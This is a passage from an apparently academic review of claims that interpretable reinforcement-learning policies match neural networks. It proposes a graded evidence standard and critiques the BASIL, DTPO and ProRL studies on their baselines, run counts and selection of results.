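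Kohler and colleagues warn that verification times for trees and networks are hard to compare because different software verifies each. Their experiment used only small networks. They generated 500 random questions per task about whether the policy ever takes an action from a given range in a given region of states. They timed only the questions where the answer was no, because a safety check aims to show that a dangerous action never occurs. Among these networks, larger ones took longer to verify. This result supports keeping policies small, but it does not show that trees are easier to verify than networks of similar size.

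Random questions also differ from the ones a safety engineer would ask, such as whether a lander ever pushes itself towards the ground when it is already close. Kohler and colleagues call designing questions that cover all the risks an open problem. Reading a policy can help, because a person may notice a dangerous rule that nobody thought to ask about.

### Whether people notice faults

People can follow simple models more easily than complex ones. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 participants to work out models' predictions and found that participants made more errors as the number of operations rose. They also found evidence for the common view that decision trees are easier to follow than neural networks.

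However, people who can follow a model can still miss its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were identical, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

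People who saw a formula with only two inputs were best at predicting the model's output. But in the first experiment, people who saw a formula were less likely to correct the model when it greatly overpriced unusual apartments, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers suggest that the extra detail distracted them. The difference essentially disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments.

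The study shows that researchers cannot assume inspection works just because a policy is easy to follow. It does not show that inspection fails, because its participants were members of the public judging one prediction at a time, not engineers checking a whole policy before its release. The note's effect suggests that giving inspectors a list of unusual states to check could help.

Rudin and colleagues themselves say that interpretable models let people decide whether to trust them but do not necessarily create trust, since people may decide not to trust a model.

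### Choosing a transparent policy despite a measured loss

A transparent policy can be safer even if it performs worse on average. In the racing table, the hand-written controller takes about four times as long per lap as the network, but it did not crash in any of its 125 runs on the five tracks. If those runs were independent, the rule of three would still allow an average crash rate of up to about 2.4%.

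Let R be mean return and p the failure rate, with T for the transparent policy and B for the black box. If each failure costs c points beyond what the reward already deducts, the transparent policy is better when

c × (p_B − p_T) > R_B − R_T.

Suppose a transparent policy earns 5 points less per episode than a black box, and each failure loses an extra 10,000 points. The transparent policy is then worth using if it prevents more than one failure in 2,000 episodes. Testing can rarely establish such a small difference. If the black box fails 10 times in 10,000 episodes and the transparent policy 5 times, researchers need about 37,000 episodes of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting any difference. Proving that a particular kind of failure can't happen can take much less work.

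People making this decision need an estimate of the loss more than a verdict on parity. In the landing example with 100 episodes per policy, the 1,024-leaf tree's estimated loss was between 7 and 45 points, and the parity test was inconclusive. Someone who knows what a landing is worth can still use that interval. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) notes that when none of the accurate models is interpretable, people can measure how much accuracy they lose by choosing an interpretable one.

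Reporting the loss would also reduce the pressure to claim parity. Rudin proposes a rule that a black box is unacceptable if an interpretable model performs equally well, but a seller could escape this rule by showing a tiny advantage. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. Buyers could then judge whether the difference in accuracy justifies using a black box. Sellers might train the interpretable model badly, which is the weak-baseline problem in reverse, but Rudin expects the risk of criticism to encourage more careful work.

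### What a safety case would include

Operators in hazardous industries such as nuclear power often have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. A parity result could support one part of a safety case for a transparent policy by showing that people lose little performance when they choose it. The safety case would also have to list the ways the policy could cause harm, provide a bound or proof for each, give reasons to believe that the simulator resembles the real environment, and cover the sensors that supply the policy's inputs.

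Some black-box policies could meet the same requirements, because software can verify small neural networks and a slow but reliable backup controller can limit the harm a policy does. Step 3 of the safety argument therefore gives a reason to prefer the transparent policy when the two perform equally well, but it does not show that every black-box policy is unsafe.

The published parity results come from small control tasks and do not establish parity for agents built on large language models. The tasks in Kohler and colleagues' comparison take between 2 and 452 numbers as input and allow at most 18 actions. A language-model agent reads and writes open-ended text, and none of the parity studies compared a transparent policy with such an agent. A language model can write a readable program that plays Pong, but the model remains a black box, and the program cannot do the model's other tasks.

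## A standard of evidence, applied to published claims

Different parity claims need different amounts of evidence, so the standard below has five grades, one for each kind of claim. It is a proposal that no journal or conference has adopted.

### Five grades of claim

- Existence: a good transparent policy exists for this task.
- Policy parity: this policy is non-inferior to a named black-box policy.
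- Method parity: this training method is non-inferior across training runs.
- New conditions: the policy or method remains non-inferior in conditions absent from training.
- Safety use: the result can support a safety argument.

| | Existence | Policy parity | Method parity | New conditions | Safety use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | A target score, set beforehand | The largest acceptable loss, set beforehand and justified by the failures it would allow | As for policy parity | The same margin, applied to scores in the new conditions | Also a limit on the rate of each dangerous failure |
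| Runs | One policy, 100 fresh episodes | One policy and one network, with enough fresh episodes to clear the margin | At least 20 training runs per side, and more if the margin requires them | As for the original claim, in every new condition | A proof for each dangerous failure, or about 3/p episodes without one to bound its rate at p |
| Baseline | Random play and the best single action | The best of several tuned types of network | The same, retrained with fresh seeds | Networks with the same inputs and equally varied training | Also the controller in use today |
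| Selection | Any search, then a retest | Equal attempts on both sides, then a retest | Settings fixed first, then every run counts | Separate conditions for training, selection and scoring | Policy frozen before the final tests, which start again after any repair |
| Tasks | One, with its version and step limit | One on which a damaged policy scores lower | Each named task passes its own test | New tasks, or ones kept out of development | The intended use, with evidence that the simulator resembles it |
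| Readability | The tested policy, published in full | People can predict its actions | Every run's policy is within a size limit | The same policy, unchanged | People find faults planted in it |
| Disclosure | Number of candidates tried | Both policies and all their episode scores | Every run, including failures | Every condition tried | Known faults, sensor errors and the assumptions behind each proof |

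A policy does not have to pass the grades in order. Someone who deploys a single tree needs policy parity, results in new conditions and the safety evidence, but not method parity.

### What comes from existing guidance

Others have already proposed most of these requirements. Patterson and colleagues recommend tuning baselines properly, retesting a selected setting with new seeds, and including simple baselines such as random play. They advise against making strong claims from five runs and warn that even 30 can be too few when a method occasionally fails badly.

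Patterson and colleagues also show why disclosure matters by trying to reproduce a result from the paper that introduced SAC. The original comparison on half-cheetah used five runs. With 30 runs, SAC's average was lower than published and its results varied more. The code included an initial phase of 10,000 random actions that the paper had not mentioned, and adding it restored the average. The spread came close to the published one only when they kept the best 5 of their 30 runs. This shows how much selecting runs could matter, though it doesn't prove that the original researchers did so. Patterson and colleagues also tuned DDPG, the baseline in that comparison, and found it competitive with SAC when neither had the random phase.

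They also suggest reporting a tolerance interval, which estimates the range that most individual runs fall into. Unlike an interval for the mean, it does not shrink toward zero width as runs accumulate, because it describes how much runs differ. A simple version uses the worst run as its lower limit. After 29 runs, researchers can be 95% confident that at least 90% of future runs would do better than the worst so far (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95).

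The margin and the non-inferiority test come from medicine, which also has reporting rules that parity studies could adopt. Under the checklist in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and Collins, 2025), a trial's summary should state whether the trial tests superiority, equivalence or non-inferiority. An abstract about a transparent policy could likewise name its grade instead of using a word such as "competitive". Medical journal editors have also required researchers to register trials publicly since 2005. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* explains that one purpose is to stop researchers from reporting only the outcomes that suit them. A dated public file listing the margin, tasks and number of runs would serve the same purpose in a parity study.

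CONSORT also recommends a figure that shows the confidence interval and the margin together. *The evolving role of placebo in non-inferiority trials*, a 2026 review, found such a figure in fewer than a quarter of the studies it examined. One trial concluded that the drug bisoprolol was non-inferior to a placebo, with a margin equivalent to a loss of 1.38, but its reported interval of −1.67 to 2.49 included larger losses. A figure would have made the contradiction obvious, although the reviewers suspect a typing error in the interval.

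Reporting rules cannot ensure that a margin is sensible. *Non-Inferiority Trials* cites an earlier finding that margins often exceed treatments' entire benefit in superiority trials for heart disease. A drug with no benefit could pass such a test. The equivalent in reinforcement learning would be a margin larger than the network's lead over random play.

The readability requirements come from neither source, because one is about drugs and the other, by Patterson and colleagues, does not discuss readable policies. The main additions are that the policy people read must be the one that achieved the return, that people must be able to find faults in it, and that each revision of a program counts as an attempt.

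### Three claims compared

The table gives the main facts about three published claims. BASIL evolves lists of rules, DTPO trains decision trees directly on the reward, and ProRL, from May 2026, searches for programs that schedule factory work.

| | BASIL | DTPO | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Cart pole, mountain car, acrobot | 4 control tasks, 13 small games and planning problems | 34 sets of scheduling problems |
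| Runs | Number not given; scores from one run per task | 3 per method | 3 per method |
| Black-box baselines | DQN | DQN and PPO | PPO, plus published scores of other networks |
| Tuning of baselines | None reported | One group of settings for all tasks | None reported; mostly library defaults |
| Uncertainty | Not reported | Standard errors | Not reported |
| Readability evidence | All three policies printed | Limit of 16 leaves; example trees printed | Example program printed |
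| Grade | Existence, provisionally, on two tasks | Existence on six tasks | Existence, for the problems it trained on |

### BASIL: reading the printed rules

Shahnazari and colleagues report that BASIL matches deep reinforcement learning in most cases. On cart pole, its policy and the DQN both scored 500, the maximum. The policy pushes right if the pole's angle is above −0.02 and its angular velocity is above −0.30, and otherwise pushes left. It ignores the cart's position, so nothing in the rule brings the cart back to the centre. The cart might eventually leave the track, but a 500-step episode could be too short to show this.

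On mountain car, BASIL scored −88.7 and DQN −108.2. The policy has five rules, and the first that applies decides the action:

1. If the velocity is above 0, accelerate right.
2. If the position is between 0.30 and 0.60 and the velocity is above −0.07, accelerate left.
3. If the position is above 0.30, accelerate right.
4. If the position is below 0.60, accelerate left.
5. If the velocity is above −0.03, accelerate right.

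The fifth rule accelerates the car left if no other rule applies, but it is never used because rules 3 and 4 cover every possible position. Rule 3 would matter only if the car rolled back from the right-hand slope at top speed, and it cannot gain that much speed so high up. In practice, the policy accelerates the car in the direction it is already moving, or left if it is at rest.

Anyone can test this policy with the task's standard equations,

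new velocity = velocity + 0.001 × (action − 1) − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position),

new position = position + new velocity,

where the actions left, none and right are 0, 1 and 2. From a start at −0.45, the car reaches the goal in a little over 90 steps. From −0.5, it swings left to −0.83 and right to 0.28, falls back to the left wall, and only then reaches the goal, after about 167 steps. Only starts above roughly −0.49, a little under half of them, allow the quicker route. If the printed cutoffs are exact, the policy therefore averages somewhere between −120 and −130. This is worse than DQN's score and misses the −110 that Shahnazari and colleagues use as the mark of success.

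Selection of a lucky score is a likely explanation for the published −88.7. BASIL scored each policy on five episodes, and all five would start in the favourable region by chance about once in 60 attempts. The search covered seven generations of 200 policies, which gave it up to 1,400 chances at a lucky score. It was also set to stop early once a policy looked nearly optimal. Retesting the chosen policy on 100 new episodes would have checked this in seconds.

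The acrobot policy has three rules, but only one affects what it does. The first can never apply because it requires the sine of an angle to be below −4, and the third chooses the same action as the fallback. Under the remaining rule, the policy pushes one way if the second arm's angular velocity is positive and the first arm's is below 0.5, and otherwise it pushes the other way. Shahnazari and colleagues describe each of the three rules as a distinct behaviour, so the policy is even simpler than they thought. Printing a policy therefore does not guarantee that anyone has read it carefully.

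The baseline is weak too. DQN's scores on mountain car and acrobot were taken when it first counted as successful, and training seems to have stopped there. It scored −94.2 on acrobot, but the DQN networks in the DTPO study averaged −65.8, which is also better than BASIL's −75.1. BASIL trained in less time than DQN, but not with fewer episodes. On cart pole it played up to 5,000 episodes (five generations of 200 policies, with five episodes each), compared with 360 for DQN.

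BASIL gets a provisional existence grade on cart pole and acrobot because its policies are public and the only missing evidence is a retest of known size. It gets no grade on mountain car. The study does not support the claim that its policies match deep reinforcement learning on any of the three tasks.

### DTPO: four wins in 17 tasks

*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* compares two decision tree methods, DTPO and VIPER, with two neural network methods, DQN and PPO. It reports that one of the two tree methods beat both networks on 4 of 17 tasks, but these wins were small relative to the standard errors.

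| Task | Better tree method | Better network | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 493.8 (DTPO) | 492.6 (PPO) | 1.1 | 7.6 |
| Frozen lake, an 8×8 grid with holes | 0.85 (VIPER) | 0.84 (DQN) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Keeping a computer network running | 1,709.4 (VIPER) | 1,707.6 (DQN) | 1.8 | 6.1 |
| Xor, a classification problem | 1,000.0 (DTPO) | 996.7 (DQN) | 3.3 | 3.3 |

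None of these differences shows that trees are better. A non-inferiority test with a margin of 10% of the better network's return is more informative than a count of wins. With t intervals computed from the published standard errors, DTPO passes on six tasks: cart pole, the smallest frozen lake, two of the three computer-network tasks, a game in which a tiger hunts an antelope, and Xor. The study reports no scores for random play, so this margin may be lenient on tasks where even a poor policy gets a high return.

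Passing with three runs per method does not establish method parity, because so few runs can easily miss an occasional failure. The networks also used the same settings on every task, and some did badly. DQN averaged only 306 on cart pole, and PPO scored half as much as DQN on Xor. Comparing DTPO with the better network on each task helps, but a tuned network might do better than both. The researchers tried various learning rates and batch sizes while developing DTPO. DTPO also keeps the best of up to 150 versions of its tree, and the study doesn't describe a similar selection for the networks.

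The study ran each trained policy for 1,000 episodes, which is often sufficient to test policy parity. However, it reports only averages over the three runs, so readers cannot compare individual trees with individual networks. VIPER's trees imitate the DQN networks, and their average scores are often almost identical, such as 9,659 and 9,658 on a stock-ordering task. Each of these averages has a standard error of over 380, but separate scores from the same runs might show parity if each tree were compared with the network it imitates.

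The statements about tree size, such as that four leaves are enough for cart pole, are based on the best of six runs. That is acceptable evidence that a small tree exists, but it does not show how often training finds one. The study's conclusion is that small trees "can sometimes perform as well as neural networks", which its evidence supports much better than a claim about the methods in general.

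### ProRL: programs for factory scheduling

In job shop scheduling, each job consists of steps that must run on particular machines in a fixed order, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. Factories often use simple rules, such as starting the shortest available step first. ProRL's programs choose among five such rules each time a machine needs work. One program in *Scheduling That Speaks* picks the job with the most work remaining if

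1.00 + 0.79 LD − 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO − 0.84 JD − 1.84 ST > 0.

The five quantities describe the state of the factory. For example, AM is the share of machines that are available. If the condition fails, a second weighted sum determines which of two other rules applies.

The study measures how much longer each schedule takes than the best known one. ProRL beat a PPO network that chose among the same five rules on 33 of the 34 problem sets, and tied on the other. On problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines, for example, ProRL's schedules took 9.1% longer than the best known ones, compared with 17.0% for PPO's. The result is so consistent across problems that three runs are enough to be confident that ProRL beats this network.

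But the network was a weak baseline. Even after 10,000 training episodes, PPO did no better on 11 of the 34 sets than a manager could do by trying each of the five rules once on every problem and keeping the best schedule. On five of those 11 sets, the results were identical, which suggests that the network may have learned to use a single rule throughout.

The study also lists published results for stronger networks on 16 of the sets. The best of these networks beat ProRL on 13 sets, but ProRL's schedules were at most about 3% longer. The study sets no margin for parity, and whether a 3% gap qualifies depends on the factory. A manager might accept that delay in exchange for a readable rule, or might lose money from it.

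ProRL also trained a separate program on each test problem, an advantage these scores do not show. Processing times are fixed, so replaying a program produces the same schedule, and keeping the best program found does not inflate its score. The existence claim is therefore solid. But the comparison needs another baseline that makes 10,000 schedules by choosing rules at random and keeps the best. The study's random baseline evidently got fewer attempts, since it did worse than some of the single rules.

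The study does not test whether a program works on a new list of jobs. If programs don't carry over, a factory with new jobs every day would need a new program every day, and someone would have to read each one. The researchers asked a language model to explain one program and left a study with human readers to future work. ProRL therefore earns the existence grade for the problems it was trained on.

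### Grades for other studies

| Study | Highest grade supported | Main evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| Marton and colleagues, SYMPOL | Existence on three control tasks | More than five runs and a margin |
| Qian and colleagues, ReShap | None | Inputs with plain meanings and strong teachers |
| Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, PromptPO | Existence on several tasks | More than three runs and several tuned baselines per task |
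| Guo and colleagues, Code Evolution for Control | None | A retest on fresh episodes |
| Ahmed and colleagues, Code to Control | Existence on Flappy Bird | Replays of the best Atari programs |
| Ringer and Tokic, pruned trees | Existence on cart pole | Number of episodes and a margin |
| Kohler and colleagues, 40,000 distilled policies | Existence on several tasks | A margin and equal attempts for the networks |
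| Bastani and colleagues, repaired toy Pong tree | Policy parity in return | A test with human readers |

The toy Pong tree gets the highest grade because it has a proof. The proof shows that the repaired tree never loses in that model of the game, so no network can keep the ball in play longer, and the comparison needs no margin or interval. The other studies' grades could be raised without new methods, mostly by rerunning existing policies.

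### Whether small laboratories could afford it

One objection is that only rich laboratories could meet this standard. Jordan and colleagues argue that rigorous comparisons of algorithms are impractical unless each run takes a few minutes and the researchers have thousands of processor cores.

Most parity claims rest on small tasks, for which meeting this standard takes little computing time. At the speeds that Shahnazari and colleagues report, 50 runs of both BASIL and DQN on all three tasks would take about 12 hours on a desktop computer. Trying 16 settings for DQN, with three runs of each, would add about 10 hours. The DTPO study needs more computing time, since one run of every method on every task takes about 160 hours on a single core. Fifty such runs would take about three weeks on the study's 16-core machine, but 50 runs of DTPO and PPO on cart pole alone would take about six hours.

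The objection is stronger for Atari games and other slow tasks, where most groups cannot complete 50 training runs. Those groups can still aim to show existence or policy parity. Patterson and colleagues are strict about stronger claims. They write that a laboratory that can afford only one rat has to do different research, and they say the same of reinforcement learning researchers who lack the resources for a proper experiment.

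A drawback of this standard is that it leaves claims about training methods on slow tasks mostly to large laboratories. Lowering it would not help, because three runs from a small laboratory would still be weak evidence about the method. Reviewers can limit the harm by judging each paper by the grade of claim it makes. A small group that publishes one readable policy, retests it properly and claims only that it exists should not have to provide 50 training runs.
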